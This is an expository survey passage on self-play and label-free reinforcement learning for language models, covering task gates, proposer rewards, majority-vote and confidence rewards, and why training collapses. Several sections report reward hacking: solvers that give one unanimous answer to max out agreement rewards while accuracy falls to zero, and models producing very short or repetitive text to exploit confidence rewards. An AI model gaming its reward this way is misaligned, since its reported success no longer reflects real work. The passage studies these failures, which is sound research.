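Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that such a system cannot acquire knowledge that is in neither the model nor the rules of its environment. They compare it to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter, and who could learn every detail of Python but not the knowledge programmers have built into real software. On this view, more compute would not remove the limit, because the missing knowledge never enters training.

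### Training without the gate

Absolute Zero uses Python both to check tasks and to grade answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses to find out which keeps training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the output of Python programs, starting from 32 example tasks.

The solver received either a grounded reward, for which Python checked each answer, or an agreement reward, equal to the fraction of its 16 answers that matched the one being scored. For example, if 12 answers are "7" and four are "9", each "7" earns 0.75 and each "9" earns 0.25, even if 9 is correct.

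The proposer always earned more when the solver did badly. Its reward was based on comparing the solver's answers with Python's output if the proposer was grounded, or with the output the proposer itself had claimed if it was ungrounded.

The gate allowed a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, the system admitted any proposal it could parse.

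The researchers repeated the experiment in a mini-language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its result. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations:

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Mini-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
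| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the mini-language. In Python, accuracy improved greatly in every run with the gate and fell almost to zero in every run without it. The ungated runs also collapsed on two tasks they had not practised, finding inputs and writing programs.

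Two different failures caused this. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 and its true accuracy close to 0. Once all 16 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the model.

With the grounded reward, the pool filled with programs with ambiguous output. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words can list them in a different order on each run, so a correct answer may not match the stored one. The proposer's reward may have encouraged such programs, because Pu and colleagues define it so that the proposer earns the full reward when the solver always fails. Absolute Zero's proposer earns nothing in that case.

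Results from the mini-language support this explanation. It can't produce ambiguous outputs, and the two ungated runs with a grounded solver did not collapse there. They finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy. The agreement reward still failed without the gate. The test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The collapses to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 are less certain.

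### A better proposer can speed up the collapse

Of the two ungated Python runs in which the solver was rewarded for agreement, the one with the grounded proposer collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver reaches agreement most easily. When agreement is what earns the reward, better tasks therefore lead the solver to the wrong goal sooner. With the gate on, a run with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

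The evidence for the paradox is thin. It comes from the speed of one pair of runs, both of which ended near zero. In the mini-language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other run.

### How much the gate can leak

Using the ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward, the researchers next let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rejected programs through the gate. The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both $\varepsilon$ and how many proposals fail the check. If half of them fail and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, every 100 proposals add 50 good tasks and 20 bad ones, so 29% of the admitted tasks are bad.

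At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on the test of output prediction, the skill it was practising, hardly changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon=0.20$ but collapsed to 0.004 at $\varepsilon=0.40$. A developer who watched only an average over a broader mix of tests would have missed this collapse, because that average was still slightly above its starting level at $\varepsilon=0.40$ and fell below it only at 0.70.

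Hou's model tolerated random errors in a tenth of its verdicts, but it trained on a fixed set of problems. In self-play, bad tasks that enter the pool also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors can multiply. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Hou's model learned from a verifier rather than from agreement.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It improved rapidly for about the first 160, while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly as the solver increasingly practised on old ones. By the time improvement stopped, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of tasks of the right difficulty, and suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

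They also tried loosening the gate to let in more variety, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 after 150 steps with a strict gate. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the run that had the same leak from the start and reached 0.668. Either leaks do more harm later in training or results vary a good deal between runs.

### Is the gate outside supervision?

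In the gated run with an ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward, neither role's reward used Python's output, but accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67. Nobody had labelled the tasks and the gate revealed no answers, so the rise might suggest that the model had taught itself to predict outputs.

But the gate is a form of outside supervision, because it applies a standard that the learner didn't supply and could not safely do without. People decided that a usable question must have one repeatable answer, and the Python interpreter checked every proposal against that rule. Unlike an ordinary verifier, the gate supervises the tasks rather than the answers. It takes little extra work here because people had already built an interpreter that can apply the rule automatically.

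It also provides little information, at most one bit per proposal. Much of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had, as in other experiments with Qwen models. A gated run with random rewards would test this. The small difference between 0.67 and 0.71 suggests that exact grading added little once the tasks were well defined.

Pu and colleagues call a strict gate sufficient for stability, but stable training can still be useless. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, Lean ensured that every proof was valid, yet the proposer learned to write long, pointless theorems. This kind of gate checks only that a question has an answer, so it can let through questions whose answers aren't worth learning.

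### How much does the proposer need to learn?

In Absolute Zero, the solve rate is supposed to guide the proposer towards useful tasks. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer and trained only the solver, the general model's overall average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The average fell at least twice as far when they restricted the tasks to output prediction or stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks.

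*CompassPlay* repeats the comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen code model. It also tests its own reward, which favours tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems would. The table shows average accuracy late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
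| Untrained model | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient direction | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The model did as well in mathematics without a reward for the proposer as it did with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. In coding, it did 1.9 points worse without the reward. The three Absolute Zero runs had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points in coding, so the reward probably helped there. There was only one run without a proposer reward, and a second could change either conclusion.

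Even without a reward, the proposer's tasks changed as the solver learned, because the two roles shared parameters. This may be why this proposer did better than the fixed one in Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, where the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could write.

The difficulty reward is also a blunt signal. If a task's true solve rate is $p$ and the system estimates it from $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is

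$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is 0.47 at a solve rate of 10%, 0.63 at 20%, 0.64 at 30% and 0.50 at 50%. The reward therefore does little to steer the proposer toward a particular difficulty within a wide range, and any single estimate is noisy. The reward also doesn't measure what a model would learn from the task.

CompassPlay's reward does contain such information, but it comes from people, through a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions. CompassPlay's lead over Absolute Zero in coding is large compared with the variation between runs, but its 2.7-point lead in mathematics is less certain because its runs had a standard deviation of 2.9. Its 200-step runs took 95 GPU-hours on average. A version of SOAR, which measures a task's value by training a copy of the solver, took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and was less accurate.

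Knowledge of the subject can also help define a useful task. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into equations. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems whose constraints share variables, and they report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, confirms that the proposer's equations have a best solution, but it cannot check whether they match the proposer's description.

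### Programs with proofs

Asking what an existing program does is simpler than asking for a useful new one. Developers usually check new programs with tests, which cover only some inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced tests with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. The proposer writes a formal specification of the allowed inputs and the required result. The solver writes a program and a proof, and Verus accepts them only if the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

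The reward measures exactly whether a program meets the specification, but the specification can still describe the task poorly. For example, if it requires only that a program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Verus never accepts a wrong program, but it sometimes fails to verify a correct one. GRPO would penalise those correct programs, so the researchers trained the solver only on programs that Verus had accepted. They didn't train the proposer. They prompted it with earlier problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's results, and requested a new problem at a chosen level. The new problems only loosely matched the requested difficulty. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at problems requested as easy and 36% at those requested as hard.

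The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen code model and 274 starting specifications. AlphaVerus, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, had translated these from human-written problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The first column covers the starting problems, and the other two cover problems the model had not trained on.

| Method | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
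|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the starting problems | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-play | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Self-play roughly doubled the score on the starting problems and on MBPP, compared with training on the starting problems alone. When the solver trained on all its answers without checking them, it lost about half of its performance and almost all of the benefit of having more problems.

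Removing the difficulty labels lowered results by an average of 5.6%, and using the same examples in every prompt lowered them by 10.6%. Generating 32,000 problems per round instead of 4,000 raised the score on the starting problems from 59.5% to 74.3%. Updating the solver more often also raised the score, with 1,000 problems giving 21.0% in a single round and 42.3% over five.

The researchers also filtered out invalid specifications, which made up about half of the proposals. This saved compute but didn't improve the results. No program can satisfy an invalid specification, so Verus would have kept those tasks out of training anyway. In Pu and colleagues' Python experiment, an ambiguous program could still produce a reward, so the system needed a separate filter.

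### Bugs in real repositories

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied self-play to existing software. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, starts with a repository (a project's collection of code files) and an environment where the program can run. One copy of the model adds a bug, and another copy with the same parameters repairs it.

The proposer first finds the project's tests and works out how to run them. It then submits one change that breaks the program and another that removes or weakens some tests so they no longer catch the bug. The solver receives the broken program and a description of the tests the proposer weakened, and must make the full set of tests pass again.

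The checks on these tasks are much stricter than Absolute Zero's. The tests must pass on the original program, and a minimum number must fail after the change. Some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The system also restores each changed file separately to confirm that every change contributes to the bug. Before grading a repair, it restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver might otherwise find the original code.

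If the solver repairs a bug in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for one it repairs half the time. Failed repairs provide further tasks, because the solver can try again on the code they leave behind.

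The starting model had 32 billion parameters and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model consistently scored higher than a model trained on the same repositories with human-written or human-selected problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the self-play model had not seen such descriptions in this training.

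Wei and colleagues also tested other versions of the system. When they just asked for a bug, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversing past changes to the project worked best. A solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse than one trained alongside a proposer. Removing the solve rate from the proposer's reward, leaving only the reward for passing the checks, made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that the proposer can learn too little from a single noisy number about how to write a better bug, which fits the results from Absolute Zero and CompassPlay.

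Programmers provided most of the supervision, even though the model received no problem descriptions or instructions for running tests. They wrote the tests that determined the reward and the working code, which supplied a correct solution to every first-round bug. Self-play turned this work into many more tasks than the programmers had written. Self-play would be harder to use where programs have few tests, or where the goal is a feature that nobody has built.

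### Long tasks in environments that keep state

Many office tasks involve a series of actions, each of which changes what the next one can do. Such tasks take a lot of work to build by hand, and a proposer that writes one without trying it may ask for something impossible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores the environment, chooses a goal and carries it out before describing the task. The system saves the final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state from the same starting point.

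This is close to the method Sukhbaatar and colleagues used with Alice and Bob, where Alice's own actions proved that a task was possible. Explorer-Zero also lets the proposer mark subtasks as checkpoints as it completes them, and saves the state at each one. A solver that doesn't finish the task earns a partial reward equal to the share of checkpoints it reached.

Suppose eight attempts at a task with four checkpoints all fail, but two of them reach two checkpoints. With a right-or-wrong reward, every advantage is zero. With checkpoints, the two better attempts get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. By the end of training in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, about 22% of attempts got no reward with checkpoints, compared with 39% without them.

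The proposer's difficulty reward is highest when the solver succeeds in half of its attempts. The proposer also receives a small reward for each checkpoint and for using a variety of actions. Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when it used checkpoints, even though rewarding them could encourage pointless steps.

They tested the method in AppWorld and in two text-based worlds, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science tasks). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld and by a 4-billion-parameter model in the other two.

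| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Self-play achieved between 84% and 92% of the gain from human-made tasks. Combining the two did best, but this took 200 more training steps than human-made tasks alone, which may explain some of its lead.

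The improvement depended on the proposer acting in the environment. When the proposer wrote tasks without trying them, and the solver's most common final state served as the right answer, the trained model scored 29.5% on AppWorld, barely above the untrained model, and 4.8% on ScienceWorld, below it. Letting the proposer act raised these scores to 45.8% and 24.7%, and adding checkpoints produced the rest of the improvement.

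The reward comes from comparing states, so it is reliable only to the extent that the proposer's description matches the saved state. An automatic filter checks that every app or object named in the description appeared in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't check that the description is complete. If the proposer sends a payment with a note but the description omits the note, the solver could do exactly what the description asks and still fail.

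Liu and colleagues say that generating AppWorld's data took five months of human work. Explorer-Zero can replace the tasks and their checks, but it still needs the simulated apps, realistic starting data and a way to reset and compare states, all of which people had already built.

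## Majority voting: a model's agreement with itself as the reward

Python and Lean can check a model's answers without human help, but most questions have no such checker. A model can still attempt a question many times, and an answer it reaches in most attempts is often more likely to be right than one it reaches once. Several methods use this agreement as an intrinsic reward. If such rewards kept working, developers would need neither stored answers nor a verifier.

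### Training on test problems without the answers

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the problems in a test without showing them the answers. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

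The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, before and after this training. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and the other three are mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
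| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from the majority vote among its own answers as from the correct answers. A model trained on one of the tests also improved on the others, so it had not just memorised its own answers.

Some of the gain probably came from better presentation. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller share than at each of the next three levels of difficulty, which suggests that weak mathematics was not the main cause of its failures there. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right, so the model may have learned to stop and state its answer. It gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. Training with majority-vote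 rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, compared with 21.4 for random rewards in a separate study. The two studies used different settings, so the difference is only a rough guide to what the votes contributed.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. In ten attempts, the model answers 15 five times, 12 three times, and 9 and 20 once each. The vote makes 15 the label. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives each "15" an advantage of +1 and every other attempt, including the three right ones, −1. With the correct label, the right attempts would have received +1.53 each and the wrong ones −0.65.

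The update makes the answer 15 more common, so 15 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round.

Using more compute to sample extra attempts does not solve the problem, because it only makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model already prefers, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the model gives only two answers to a question and is right 55% of the time. The majority will be right in 62% of votes with 9 attempts and about 79% with 63 attempts. But if the model is right only 45% of the time, going from 9 to 63 attempts lowers the majority's accuracy from 38% to about 21%.

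Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why voting can still work on hard problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the first votes were right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the vote chose a wrong label, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned a reward of 0, which the researchers call a "lucky hit".

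The 92% figure overstates the reward's quality. Only about 13% of the model's attempts were right at first, so a reward of 0 for every attempt would have been correct about 87% of the time and given the model nothing to learn from. The errors also occur where the update is strongest. If two of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other eight all differ, the two wrong attempts get +2 each and the others get −0.5, even if one of those eight is right. The improvement on AIME 2024 more likely came from problems on which the vote was right, and from habits that carried over to the other problems.

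Later methods try to make the label more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bare majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how the label's reliability varies between problems when attempts are limited. These methods can avoid weak majorities, but they can't detect a wrong answer that has a strong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check the attempts, which can correct such a mistake but brings back an outside verifier.

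### R-Zero and questions that split the vote

TTRL still needs people to supply the problems. *R-Zero* (2025) introduced a system in which a proposer writes the questions and the solver's majority vote supplies the labels. If $m$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

$$r=1-2\left|m-\tfrac12\right|$$

The proposer's reward is 1 if five of the solver's ten attempts agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten agree. R-Zero also penalises repeated questions. The proposer and the solver train in turn, so the questions should get harder as the solver improves. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and by 7.54 points on general reasoning benchmarks.

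The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. VentureBeat reports that R-Zero's developers checked the labels against the answers of a much stronger model and found that accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. One developer told the outlet that this is a fundamental problem for such systems.

The proposer's reward probably contributes to the decline. It is highest when half of the solver's attempts disagree with the label, and an ambiguous question can split the solver's answers just as well as a difficult one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, makes the related criticism that the reward measures how confused the solver is rather than whether a question would teach it anything useful. Absolute Zero's proposer also seeks difficult tasks, but Python checks the answers just as accurately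 for hard programs as for easy ones.

### Why training reinforces the first majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what happens when a model trains on its own votes for many rounds. They start with an idealised update that maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy. If the model gives the majority answer with probability $p$, the update changes this to

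$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

In the example with ten attempts, suppose the model answers 15 with probability 50% and 12 with probability 30%. With $\beta=1$, three rounds raise the probability of 15 to 73%, 88% and then 95%. The probability of 12 falls to 16%, 7% and then 3%.

Their theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is likely if each vote includes enough attempts, and that every update increases that answer's share. Under these assumptions, the model converges on giving the first majority answer every time. The lines of reasoning that lead to that answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, and those that lead to other answers disappear. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they extend the analysis to rewards for confidence. The second assumption alone would allow the share to level off below 100%,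 so the theorem's rapid convergence is best understood as a property of the idealised update, since a real training step moves only part of the way.

If both assumptions held for every problem, training could at best raise the accuracy of a single attempt to that of the majority vote before training. But when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems, its average single-attempt accuracy rose to more than 20 points above that level. The majority answer must therefore have changed on some problems.

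Experiments by He and colleagues suggest how this can happen. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more confident, but its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. They then trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems. These were not a random sample, since they were the same two that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly. But the results show that training on one problem can change the majority answer on another, which an analysis of one problem at a time leaves out.

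### Five rewards, and how each one failed

He and colleagues then compared voting with four rewards for confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns more | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from equal | Gradual decline |
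| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all tokens, so it strongly favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes this bias toward short answers, but a model can raise the average by adding repetitive, predictable text.

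At first, training on votes matched or exceeded training on the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems fell. The batch size, the number of attempts, the sampling temperature and the penalty for moving away from the original model affected when accuracy collapsed, but almost every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the collapse happened after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

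He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their results for other models vary more. With the voting reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward accuracy collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's was near zero by step 200. A 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. It might have collapsed in a longer run, but its starting ability made a large difference.

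### The collapse step as a test of a model

He et al. use this difference to predict which models will benefit from ordinary RLVR. They train a model on its own votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from training on correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1.

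The test needs no correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Testing all seven this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the RLVR runs. The results show that the test can separate weak candidates from strong ones, but with only seven models in two clusters, they provide less evidence about whether it can rank models within a cluster.

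### Why a small set of problems is safer

The number of training problems also affects whether a model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer, but on sets of 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. This may explain why voting looked so reliable in TTRL's experiments on small tests. He et al. also found voting stable on the 40 problems of AMC 2023.

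They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its original policy as the one trained on 512. Each problem in the smaller set came up 600 times. When all the sampled answers to a problem agree, there is no update, so the model may have been stable partly because it had stopped learning.

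A more extreme test used 32 problems on which almost all the first votes were wrong. The model became confident in the wrong answers but still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than learning correct solutions, perhaps more consistent reasoning or presentation.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation of how collapse spreads between problems. In Ding's simplified model, there are $N$ problems with two possible answers, A and B. The learner's preference on problem $i$ is

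$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

A positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could be a general bias towards short answers or a particular number. If the learner chooses A with probability $p$ and each vote has three attempts, the average push on its preference is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$. Training then changes each preference at the rate

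$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the learner more confident in its current answer to problem $i$. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because training visits each problem less often. The second term moves all the preferences in the same direction, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

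If the learner favours A on half the problems and B on the other half, their effects on $v$ cancel. Random variation soon gives one answer a slight lead, which shifts $v$. That shift moves the learner towards the leading answer on problems where it is undecided, and the votes on those problems shift $v$ further. A problem stops amplifying the shift once the learner chooses one answer to it more than about 79% of the time. The learner reaches that confidence quickly when there are few problems, but with many, the shared bias has longer to grow and may switch the minority of problems to the leading answer.

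In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold was about 536 problems, and halving $\lambda$ roughly quadrupled it. Above the threshold, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. Ding chose $\lambda$ by hand, so the similarity to He and colleagues' threshold is not evidence for the theory.

A test on a small Transformer is better evidence. The network had to decide which half of a six-digit sequence had the larger sum. Ding removed the shared bias by redesigning the network so that swapping the halves always reversed its preference. The redesigned network never collapsed, but when Ding added a shared bias back, it collapsed again. However, predictions of whether a network would collapse, based on measurements taken before training, were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

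Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across the problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but the network then learned a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

### Can a closed loop add information?

A general argument suggests that no reward computed from a model's own outputs can work indefinitely. Let $T$ be the facts that the model should learn, $W_0$ its parameters before training and $W_1$ its parameters afterwards. If the training data depend on $T$ only through $W_0$, then

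$$I(T;W_1)\le I(T;W_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Voting, filtering and rewriting can preserve this information or lose it, but they can't increase it. A model that has never seen any evidence of someone's date of birth can't discover it by taking a vote.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept this limit but argue that it ignores the computation needed to work out what existing information implies. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so telling someone that they are 83 and 97 adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it helps a person who can't easily work them out. A model can likewise turn what its parameters imply into something it can use directly.

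To measure this, Liu and colleagues use epiplexity, a recent concept from other researchers. Consider all the predictors $P$ that fit within a given size and computing budget. The best one for data $X$ minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the predictor's description and the second term is the uncertainty that remains. Epiplexity is the length of the best predictor, a measure of how much structure a limited learner can extract. It is low for trivial data, which have little structure, and for random noise, which has none that helps. The same data can look like noise to a small model and contain useful structure for a larger one.

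The closed-loop argument rules out self-improvement only if the model can already use everything its parameters imply. The argument holds for facts the model never encountered, because there is nothing more to extract. It doesn't hold for mathematics, because a model may know the rules and still fail to work out their consequences. Self-play in Go also relied on this difference between knowing the rules and working out what follows from them, since the rules determine the best move but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation.

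However, computation helps only if the training loop can separate better results from worse ones. Suppose a model is right in 60% of single attempts and its majority vote is right on 75% of problems. Training the model on the majority answers can close some of that gap. Once all the attempts agree, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single attempt, so further training on it brings no improvement.

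A model can sometimes do better by checking its answers. He et al. trained two small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged its own solutions when given a separate prompt, and both improved more with this reward than with an entropy reward. The accuracy of the judgements fell around step 200, then recovered. A model's judgement can be more reliable than its attempt because checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic, while finding one takes a search. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so even an easy check depends on the model's ability to do it.

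Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-play keeps producing useful structure. In a system modelled on Absolute Zero, the tasks' epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, fluctuated sharply over the rounds instead of rising, while the solver got worse. They also cite R-Zero, whose performance peaked early and then declined. Their remedies include larger models and a regular supply of outside material, such as documents chosen to match the solver's current weaknesses. The experiments were small, and the researchers acknowledge that epiplexity is not yet well tested and that the structure it measures may be irrelevant to the task.

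### Why did agreement work behind a gate?

The finding that rewards for agreement eventually collapse seems to conflict with the gate experiments in Python, where such a reward remained stable as long as a filter admitted only programs with a repeatable output. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Pu and colleagues, with the gate | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
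| Tasks | Predicting the output of self-written programs | About 17,000 existing mathematics problems |
| Reward | Share of 16 attempts that agree | 1 for matching the majority |
| Training | Accuracy of 0.67 at about step 450 | Collapse at about step 1,000 with the most stable settings |

The gate cannot be the whole explanation, because it ensures that every question has one definite answer, and the mathematics problems already had that property. A strict gate is therefore probably enough for stability only on some tasks or for a limited time.

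Run length may explain much of the difference. A gated run that looks stable at step 450 could still collapse by step 1,000. The model matters too, since some that He and colleagues tested lasted far longer than others before collapsing.

The type of task may also have protected the gated runs. With a strict gate, the solver's average reward was only 0.16 above its true accuracy on the training tasks, so agreement usually meant the answer was right. A model that makes a mistake while tracing a program may get a different wrong result each time, while a common misconception in mathematics can lead many attempts to the same wrong answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

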